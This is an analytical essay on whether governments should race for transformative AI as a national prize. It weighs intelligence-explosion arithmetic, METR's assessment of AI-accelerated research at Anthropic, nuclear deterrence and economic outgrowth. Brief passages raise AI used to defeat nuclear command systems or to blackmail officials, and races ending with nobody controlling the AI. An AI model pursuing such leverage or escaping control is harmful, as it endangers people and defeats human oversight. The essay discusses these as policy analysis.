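# Should governments treat transformative AI as a national strategic prize?

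## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is AI that changes economies and national power on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Many officials, company leaders and researchers believe that it is coming, that whoever first controls it will gain lasting power over everyone else, and that governments should therefore race for it, guard it or take it over. This reasoning is the prize argument, and critics dispute nearly every step of it.

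The argument already shapes policy in Washington. In January 2025 President Donald Trump issued an order, which appears in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, making it US policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. His administration writes on the web page for its *AI Action Plan* that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and that it will win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), which argues against racing, quotes Trump's shorter version: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

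On 30 November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies called for restrictions that are in tension with the prize argument. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a law to bind his own industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on future systems in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Sweeping Democratic victories in the midterm elections had by then made safety legislation more likely, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Congress therefore has a decision to make about such legislation. But Amodei's essay also says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants both a law that restrains the industry and a lead over authoritarian states. Many people want both, which is a reason to examine each part of the prize argument before accepting or rejecting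 it.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the gap could be as wide as the one between people and frogs. Neither term has an agreed test. A few researchers think AGI has already arrived, while others expect it decades from now, partly because they define it differently.

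"Transformative" describes an AI system's effects rather than how it thinks. A system that fell short of AGI could still transform an economy if it were good at the right tasks, and an AGI might change very little for years if firms and armies were slow to adopt it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as more capable ones are released. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, and it comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

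An intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Engineers use a model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The successor does that work better, so the next generation arrives sooner, and the cycle repeats. Better AI could also design better chips and help make more of them, and each improvement attracts investment that pays for more hardware. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages are arguably visible already, since AI coding agents now do a crucial part of AI engineering. Anthropic takes the possibility seriously enough to act on it. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable.

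The US government has meanwhile made this vocabulary harder to use. In September 2026 Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that US documents would replace "artificial" with "super", as Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. A week later he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI"; the text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The new term would seem to cover even an ordinary spam filter, because the order's definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, refers to the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence. That definition is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that humans set.

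The new term may spread beyond the government. In late November Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make it mandatory, though The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that neither the White House nor the regulator immediately gave details. In an American official document, "super intelligence", written as two words, means AI in general. The single word "superintelligence" keeps the meaning researchers gave it, which is machines that outthink people. An official's promise to lead the world in "super intelligence" is therefore not a promise about such machines.

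### The five premises

People seldom state the prize argument in full. Set out step by step, it runs:

1. Advanced AI will change national power profoundly.
2. Few actors will control it.
3. The first to control it gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
4. It matters greatly which state that is.
5. A state does better by racing for it, denying it to rivals or seizing control of it than by agreeing with rivals on limits.

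Conclusion: governments should treat transformative AI as a national prize, something their nation must win.

This argument is better than its slogans suggest. If an intelligence explosion is possible, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and a government that waited for proof would get it too late. If a dictatorship is ahead, the rest of the world might not get another chance to object. An agreement with a rival is worth little to a state that cannot check whether the rival is keeping it.

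The premises are different kinds of claim. Three are forecasts about AI and its industry: that AI will change national power, that few will control it, and that the first to develop it will dominate. The premise that it matters which state wins is a judgement about governments. Advocates of the race usually defend it by presenting a choice between American AI with democratic values and a Chinese alternative under the Communist Party. That defence has become harder to make because many Americans now see their own government as increasingly authoritarian, as Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* observed in July 2025. The last premise is about strategy, and it combines policies that a government could adopt separately.

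The conclusion needs all five, and many serious people accept only some of them. Amodei believes that AI will be enormously powerful and that authoritarian states must not build it first, yet he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. He also writes of "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that few will control it. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, says he is not sceptical of AI, but he doubts that arriving first would be decisive, because Chinese laboratories would probably follow closely; Sam Roggeveen quotes him at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility of dominance seriously but draw the opposite policy from it, because they think a race could end with the rival ahead, with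 a war, or with nobody in control of the AI.

### Where the argument came from

The idea predates current AI systems. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the phrase "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom was considering what might happen if machines became more intelligent than people, and in his analysis the holder need not be a state.

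Ten years later the idea had become advice to governments. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The title of one chapter, "The free world must prevail", conveys its general argument. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Trump issued his order on AI dominance within about two months of the Commission's report. In July 2025 he spoke at an event called "Winning the AI Race" and said of the race that "America is going to win it", according to Axios.

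The argument went from a book by the philosopher Bostrom to a presidential speech in roughly a decade. Bostrom claimed that if a superintelligence appeared quickly enough, its owner might dominate, but the president presented both the race and America's victory in it as settled facts.

### What "prize" can mean

Someone who calls AI a strategic prize may be predicting that rival states will behave as if it were one, or recommending that their own state do the same. The prediction can be right even if the recommendation is wrong. Suppose an analyst in Washington concludes that Beijing will spend whatever it takes to reach superintelligence first. The analyst could be right about Beijing even if superintelligence gave its owner no lasting advantage. An official who reads the report and decides that the United States must therefore race also needs to show either that the prize is real or that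 coming second would do damage even if it is not.

Much writing on the subject moves straight from the prediction to the recommendation. Altman and Brockman write that "countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems". They could be describing what governments want or saying what governments ought to want, and a reader in a defence ministry will probably understand them to mean both.

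The prediction can also be self-fulfilling. If Washington races because it expects Beijing to race, Beijing then has good evidence that Washington is racing. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Rendall and colleagues worry about this because, on their reading, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, the prediction is currently too weak to justify the policy based on it.

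"Prize" also blurs the difference between something only one side can hold and a benefit that many can share. Three older technologies show the range:

- The atomic bomb was a weapon that one country held alone, for four years.
- The Moon landing was a first that only one country could claim, and both competitors then gave up sending people further into space for decades.
- Electricity enriched every country that wired its homes and factories, whoever had built the first generator.

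Building the atomic bomb first mattered enormously during a war for survival, but even the bomb was a poor guarantee of dominance a few years later. Roggeveen points out that the Second World War would surely have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. It is much less clear that coming second, third or fourth made such a difference in the Cold War.

On the page for its *AI Action Plan*, the US administration says that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap broad economic and security benefits. That describes a contest for market share, which is not much like the race for the bomb because the runner-up still has a large industry. It is a reason to invest and export, but it does not justify the risks that a government might accept to keep a rival from permanent domination. Anyone who defends those risks needs the stronger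 claim that the winner could dominate permanently.

### Will AI be transformative at all?

Everything above assumes that AI will change national power profoundly, and the case for this rests partly on what researchers expect. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave a 50% chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half also saw at least an even chance that technological development would become more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Many forecasters have since moved their dates closer. In a 2025 paper on the intelligence explosion, which Rendall and colleagues also quote, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a century's worth of technological progress in a decade likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down. These are opinions, and building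 AI does not make someone an expert on economic growth.

Recent results lend the expectations some support. In October 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits (the sequences of operations a quantum computer carries out) for eight computational tasks. According to Business Standard, the model worked without human input between rounds, and some of its designs beat previously published ones by a factor of ten or more. On 30 November the company disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind encryption standards meant to last for decades. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power. It still alarmed cryptographers enough for them to form an emergency review group.

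Both results come from the company that built the models, and each is a single achievement. They show that AI can do some original technical work at a high level, but they don't measure general ability. There is no good measure of it; Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and often off target.

The best-known opposing view is that AI is a "normal technology", as the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it in a 2025 essay. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They argue that an invention changes an economy only as fast as firms, public services and armed forces can reorganise themselves around it, which has usually taken decades. Rendall and colleagues, who lean the other way, concede that this is a strong point, because even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production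 before it reaches everyday use. A better circuit design, for example, does not by itself put a working quantum computer in a factory.

Other sceptics dispute the intelligence explosion itself. Rendall and colleagues say the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025) may be among the strongest cases against it. Some go further and deny that superintelligence is coming at all. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein did so in November 2026, in remarks reported by Common Dreams. She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the software.

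Recent results weaken the claim that AI has reached its ceiling more than they weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They show AI systems doing original work in mathematics and engineering, but give little indication of how quickly a steel company or a navy will change the way it works. Nobody has yet shown that AI that speeds up research can also speed up its own adoption.

A slow transformation would still count, because industrialisation took generations and still changed the ranking of states. AI could therefore change national power even if the sceptics are right about the pace. But the case for urgency would be weaker. If the change takes thirty years, a country that starts one year late has twenty-nine years to copy, buy or steal what it lacks.

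## Whether the first state to get there could dominate the rest

States have often been first with a technology, but none has ever dominated all its rivals as a result. The third premise of the prize argument, that the first to control advanced AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage, therefore needs a specific account of how a head start would turn into power. Its defenders offer three: AI that improves AI would turn a small lead into an enormous one, AI would let its owner disarm a nuclear rival, or the leading country's economy would grow until all others hardly mattered.

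### What a decisive strategic advantage is

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage, which requires enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use a version in which the holder can get the outcomes it prefers across every lever of power and can also keep that position indefinitely. Under both definitions, the holder must be able to prevail over even its strongest rival.

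A lead, a monopoly and military superiority are all weaker than dominance, though people often mistake them for it. A lead means being ahead by some months or some margin of quality. A monopoly means that nobody else has the technology, but not necessarily that its owner can make others do what it wants. Military superiority means that a state would win most battles, though its rival might still inflict enough damage to make the war not worth starting.

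Overwhelming military superiority gives a state surprisingly little leverage over a country that can destroy a few cities. The political scientist James Fearon uses the example of North Korea in a chapter of RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States, a tiny economy, and thousands fewer nuclear warheads. Yet the United States cannot safely invade, and it has not managed to make the Kim family stop developing nuclear weapons.

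### The American atomic monopoly

Sole possession of a revolutionary weapon did not let the United States dominate the Soviet Union. From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. During those four years, the Soviet Union installed communist governments across Eastern Europe, rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and blockaded West Berlin for almost eleven months. The United States and its allies supplied the city by air.

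The United States lacked the means and the will to dominate the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and it needed bases abroad to get them within range of Soviet targets. Destroying cities would not have let it occupy the country, and the Soviet army could have responded by invading Western Europe. American leaders also did not want to start another world war. A few people thought they should at least threaten one, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against nuclear weapons. He argued for using the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control of them.

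The American nuclear monopoly did not last. Soviet scientists were capable and had help from spies, including Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. The first Soviet device was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki.

Experts and officials regularly compare superintelligence to the American nuclear monopoly, according to an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that examines the analogy. Those who think the first state to build transformative AI could dominate the rest can fairly reply that a bomb does not help anyone design the next bomb or build the next bomber, while AI might do both. An AI monopoly could also supply the stockpile the United States lacked, if AI made factories much more productive. But the example shows that a monopoly needs some further mechanism to become domination, and that this mechanism has to work before the secret gets out.

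### An intelligence explosion that stretches a small lead

The first route begins when AI does enough AI research to speed it up sharply. The first state to reach this point improves its AI faster than rivals that still depend mainly on human researchers, and its lead grows until they reach it too.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leading state is four months ahead when its AI begins to make research ten times faster. By the time the follower reaches the same point four months later, the leader has made forty months' worth of ordinary progress, so its lead has grown from four months to more than three years.

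The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Illustration | Leader's advantage once the follower has the same speed-up |
|---|---|
| Research becomes ten times faster; the follower arrives four months later | 40 months of ordinary progress |
| Research becomes only twice as fast | 8 months |
| Ten times faster, but the follower copies published methods and arrives after two months | 20 months |
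| Ten times faster, but the follower steals the leader's model after three months and needs one more to get it running | 10 months |

Even the forty-month figure can be misleading, because once the follower has the same speed-up, it needs only four months to reach the point where the leader now stands. In calendar time it is exactly as far behind as it was at the start, but the difference in quality between the two sides' AI on any given day has grown. For that difference to be decisive, the leader must either do something irreversible within about four months or find another way to hold the follower back, such as cutting off its supply of chips.

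Copying has been quick so far. OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through problems at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, the following January. Forethought points out that merely announcing o1, with a graph showing how its performance rose with the computing power used on each problem, made such systems much easier to reproduce. Selling access to a model also gives rivals material to train on. Theft could be even quicker, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

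One four-month interval in 2024 and 2025 is weak evidence about the gap between leaders and followers today. Comparisons between released models may also understate the leader's position. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic completed training runs for three models between July and October 2026 without releasing them. A rival cannot train on the outputs of a model that nobody outside the company can use. A government that wanted to keep its lead would presumably keep its best models secret for much longer.

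### Whether AI is speeding up research enough

The ten in the illustration is an assumption. It matters what the real number is and whether it keeps rising, as it would in an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when that would happen. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect the search for still better ones in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse, since researchers find the easy ideas first. They also produce more capable AI, which then helps with the research. The condition for progress to keep accelerating, with the number of researchers and the amount of computing power held fixed, is:

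direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose, for illustration, that the direct effect is 0.5, that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.9, which is below 1, so progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the last figure rises to 0.8, the total is 1.14 and progress accelerates by itself. A modest improvement in how much AI helps researchers can therefore turn slowing progress into accelerating progress. In ordinary industries, from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so they need ever more researchers to maintain steady growth.

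Using rough real-world numbers in the model, Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The loop was therefore not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though the evidence suggests it has been getting stronger. In a July 2026 note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

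The paper also gives reasons why an acceleration might not last. Laboratories might run short of computing power for experiments, good data, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue. AI might also speed up only some parts of the work. If a program already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, for example, even a perfect AI engineer can at most double its efficiency, and the tasks AI does badly then limit further progress.

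Another possibility, which matters even more for the prize argument, is that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms without getting much better at anything else. The country that owned it would be far ahead in AI research but have a fairly ordinary economy and army.

Evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. On 22 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for" the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

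METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed six weeks later. Anthropic had given outside researchers access to internal data and staff for the assessment. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so one year brought about as much progress as two years had earlier. According to The Indian Express, METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Humans were still in charge of the research, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

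Anthropic then changed its own assessment. Its safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on models it expected to have, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier it had judged, with stated uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

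Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would risk giving others a "roadmap" for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He may well be right, but if so, the advantage has the same weakness that ended the atomic monopoly, because it consists partly of knowledge that a rival could use as soon as it obtained it.

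A speed-up of 1.9 is far below ten. In the illustration, it would extend a four-month lead to less than eight months, and only if the follower got no similar help from its own AI in the meantime. On current evidence, the first route does not lead to domination.

Defenders reply that the current figure is misleading because it is rising and few people expected it to. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts AI that improves itself without human help less than a year away, and stresses that METR observed no clear bottleneck.

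This is a serious reply, but another of METR's findings makes the extrapolation look doubtful. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, yet measured progress had not doubled. The two figures cover different periods, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet. The employees may also overestimate how much the model helps them, or progress may be limited by something other than their work, such as computing power for experiments. Anyone outside the company would need the redacted pages to tell which explanation is right.

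### Defeating a nuclear deterrent

A state with far better AI than anyone else's would still face rivals with nuclear weapons. Those rivals are protected by their ability to hit back after an attack, which strategists call a second strike. Rendall and colleagues report the worry that AI might find and destroy a country's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that lets nothing through. AI might also break into the command systems leaders use to order a launch. Any of these would take away the protection that North Korea has and the Soviet Union lacked before 1949.

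An attacker trying to destroy every weapon has to find and track all the submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles, and hit them at the same time. In a hypothetical case where the target has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is about 13%, and on average two survive. If the chance against each weapon is 99.99%, the chance of destroying them all rises to about 98%.

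Fearon argues that even if AI could provide the extra reliability, the attacker could not be sure of having it. The operation would depend on thousands of uncertain steps by sensors, missiles and people, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. A leader would have to risk several cities on an estimate that no test could confirm.

The target state could also take countermeasures, such as building decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear deterrence and argues that combining the data from all the sensors may be more than any computer can manage. Fearon also repeats a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy vessels could not hunt them.

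Missile defence has to be almost perfect to make a nuclear war tolerable, and attackers have many ways round it. Missiles that change course at random are hard to intercept, because even a superintelligence could not predict their route. A country could also attack without missiles. Fearon asks why people who can smuggle huge quantities of drugs across a border could not smuggle small nuclear devices. American work on missile defence is apparently part of the reason Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no such defence could stop.

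A cyber attack on command systems looks more promising, because it needs little new hardware and the victim might not notice it. But its effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly by destroying the weapons or overthrowing the government. The defender can keep critical systems disconnected from outside networks and use paper tables of random codes to authenticate orders. Fearon concedes that he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail officers and leaders, though he adds that the victim might then have several more serious problems than its nuclear weapons.

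He also objects to assuming that AI could do anything physics allows. If it could, he argues, racing for it would make no sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

Defenders of the premise have the most room to reply on timing. Countermeasures take time, and a government that did not know how good its rival's AI had become might not start on them soon enough. Fearon himself allows that the speed and effectiveness of the response would depend on politics and organisation. But the attacker also needs time to build sensors, missiles or interceptors and train people to use them. Dispersing launchers and putting out decoys is likely to be faster than building a system to find all the launchers. Patell and Guest think it is far from clear that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, and they stress that the attacker must get the expected damage from retaliation below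 a disastrous level.

Fearon argues persuasively that a lead in AI would not let a state conquer a nuclear power or coerce it over its vital interests, but this does not rule out every form of domination. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would have to rely on an ally's. A state with much better AI might also win limited wars against a nuclear power. Fearon accepts that better targeting could help China in an attack on Taiwan, and that a one-sided ability to disable an enemy's military networks could be very powerful for a while. These would be large gains for the first state to get there, but they would amount to ordinary military superiority.

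An article for LawAI argues that if AGI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", and that if AGI undermines deterrence, it gravely threatens international security whoever wins. A rival that expects to lose its deterrent also has a reason to attack before that happens. The military route to dominance may therefore be most dangerous when people merely believe it would work.

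### Outgrowing everyone else

In the third route, a country gains a large enough share of the world's output that it could outspend, outbuild and outlast all the others together. It would get there without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

Under ordinary exponential growth, an economic lead does not turn into dominance by itself. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. Forethought argues that AGI and robots would change this. Today a country that gets richer cannot simply buy more workers, because people take decades to grow up. It could buy more robots, and their output would pay for still more. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

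Forethought models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is the strength of the feedback. If k is 0.01 and two countries start with outputs of 2 and 1, in invented units, then after 25 years their outputs are 4 and 1.33, and the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller. After 40 years they are 10 and 1.67, and it is six times the size. By year 50 the equation gives the larger country infinite output, so real limits must break the pattern before then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

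Countries that trade with one another grow more like a single economy, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc made up of everyone else. A country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks AI could raise the US share above that level, since a rise like Britain's during the Industrial Revolution would bring it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

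A leader with that much output would still depend on other countries, because no country can make advanced chips alone. In Forethought's hypothetical case, cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. A government that expected its economy to double every year could consider that loss acceptable.

Forethought finds it much harder to answer the objection that followers can copy the leader. The leader has to discover new technologies, while followers can take them apart and imitate them, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. The need for physical production makes this worse for the leader, because American AI would be most valuable when it worked with factories, raw materials and workers, most of which are in other countries. If an American company sold its AI's help to a German manufacturer, the new robots would be built in Germany,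 and the next generation would probably start there too. The US government could ban such sales, but American companies would then lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese competitors.

Physical production also reduces the first route's advantage. Software can spread to a million computers in an afternoon, but factories take much longer to build. Fearon adds that a new weapon such as a drone swarm also requires training and thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Forethought guesses that after AGI the stock of machines and buildings could double in about a year. Even at that rate, a country that began four months before an equal rival would have only about 26% more physical capital. It would have to go through this much slower process to turn the forty months of research progress in the earlier illustration into tanks, power stations or chips.

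Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. If it succeeded, it might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. That part of the argument is very speculative because it assumes that other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons, would let one government take most of the solar system.

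Forethought thinks the most likely version is a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries. The advantage would then belong to a coalition rather than a single country, and holding the coalition together would matter as much as arriving first. Some members could also later outgrow the others in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the other 25. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments might prevent this, but an ally that Washington asked to join would want to know whether it risked being left behind.

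## What the United States and China are competing for

Each route to domination begins with one country having far better AI than anyone else. Officials who say their country must lead in AI do not always mean this kind of lead. They may want it to develop the most capable model first, or to use AI more widely than other countries do in its factories, hospitals, offices and armed forces. Economists call the spread of a technology into use "diffusion".

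The two goals require different things. Building the most capable model takes a few very good researchers, enormous data centres and, if the developer wants to stay ahead, secrecy. Diffusion takes cheap models, workers who know how to use them, and managers and regulators who let them do so. The goals can also conflict. A company that publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, speeds up diffusion but gives its work to competitors.

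The argument for treating transformative AI as a national prize depends on the importance of developing it first. If China's government mainly wants widespread adoption of AI, much of the urgency in the American version of the argument comes from competing with a country that is not trying to be first.

### How diffusion makes countries powerful

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the country that benefits most from a general-purpose technology such as electricity is the one that spreads it to the most industries, a process called diffusion. These technologies matter most in his theory. They keep improving for decades, have uses in almost every industry, and lead to further inventions in the industries that adopt them. Since so many industries share the gains, the inventor's profits are a small part of the total. Ding is arguing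 against a familiar account in which a country invents a major new industry, earns monopoly profits from it and uses the wealth to overtake its rivals.

That takes a long time because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, firms have to reorganise first. Factory owners who swapped a steam engine for one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Changes like this depend more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant scientists. Ding therefore looks at the institutions that train and connect such engineers: technical colleges, professional societies that set common standards, and ties between universities and ordinary firms. A country where these institutions are good adopts new technology faster, its productivity rises across many industries, and eventually its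 military power grows too.

In Ding's account of how the United States overtook Britain, Britain developed a process in the late 1700s that made wrought iron cheap. Ding told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that iron goods did not make up a large share of British exports. The process had its main effect on growth only from about 1815, after cheap iron had led to precision machining and iron machinery had begun to spread.

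The United States then put precision machining to wider use than Britain did. American manufacturers used machine tools to cut wood and metal parts so exactly that the parts were interchangeable, and craftsmen no longer had to file each one by hand. Gun makers adopted the method early, and makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars followed because similar machines could cut their parts. Colleges founded with federal land grants trained mechanical engineers, and engineering societies agreed on standard sizes for parts such as screws. Between 1870 and 1914 the United States replaced Britain as the leading economy. Ding told The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy, that the United States did this while it was still far from the frontier of scientific research. Britain and Germany were ahead of it in chemicals.

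Ding finds a similar pattern in the 1980s. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, but computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and Japan did not overtake the United States.

Three industrial revolutions are a small sample. The United States also had a growing population, plenty of coal and an enormous home market, so it is hard to say how much machine tools contributed to its rise. Still, the case counts against the view that the country that invents a technology benefits most from it, because America overtook Britain partly with techniques that had grown out of British ones.

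### Whether AI would spread the same way

Ding's mechanism depends on a shortage of people who can fit the technology to the job. Unlike electricity, AI may be able to relieve that shortage itself. A system good enough to do research could presumably also rewrite a company's software, teach its staff and design its new machines. The country with the most capable AI would then also adopt it fastest, so being first would achieve both goals. And if an intelligence explosion gave a state a decisive military advantage within months, how widely its rival had adopted AI would hardly matter.

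How much of this is right depends on what slows adoption. Better AI can supply skills that companies lack, but it helps much less when they lack permission or equipment. *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025) attributes slow adoption in fields such as health care to distrust or poor understanding of the technology, complicated regulation, and a lack of clear standards for managing risk. A more capable model might give a sceptical hospital manager clearer explanations, but it might also worry regulators more.

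In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with 35 years' experience of business in China, writes that the US armed forces can take more than a year to certify a model for national security work. He cites reports that the planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. American companies had much better models by then, but the military apparently could not use them. But a government that thought a war depended on the newest model would probably speed up certification.

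The objection also depends on the leader keeping its AI to itself. A follower that can download a model nearly as good gets nearly as much help with adoption. The objection is therefore most convincing for work that people do entirely on computers, with a model that no other country has. The history of electricity is still the better guide for steelworks and hospitals.

### What the American government wants

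The White House's Action Plan includes both goals, stating that America must have the world's most powerful AI systems and lead in applying them. It identifies the bottleneck as slow adoption, especially in large organisations, rather than a shortage of models. Its remedies include centres where companies can test AI with regulators' help, national standards for AI in fields such as energy and agriculture, and a "try-first" culture in industry. It supports open-weight models because they could become the standard for some kinds of business and research worldwide.

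The introduction compares the contest to the space race and promises new materials, medicines and sources of energy. It mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence, and most of it is consistent with a strategy of winning by diffusion.

In practice, American policy leans towards developing the most advanced AI. The bank JPMorganChase, in *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), points to faster energy permits for data centres, fewer rules for AI companies, and Stargate, an initiative to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI infrastructure. It describes the American strategy as a bet that the most advanced AI will bring an unassailable strategic advantage.

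The reasoning behind the policy has changed, however. According to the bank, Biden administration officials assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got it first, so they concentrated on holding China back. The Trump administration puts more weight on commercial leadership and does not commit to one view of where AI is going. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's insistence in September 2026 that "we are leading China, and all others", which would suit either goal. They also observe that the United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China, which suggests to them that it has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either.

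The American effort to reach AGI is mostly corporate. Private investors fund it, and the government encourages it. Companies can pursue AGI for their own reasons, whatever officials believe about national power.

### What the Chinese government wants

In 2017, China announced a plan to catch up with the leading AI countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Recent Chinese documents put much more emphasis on using AI.

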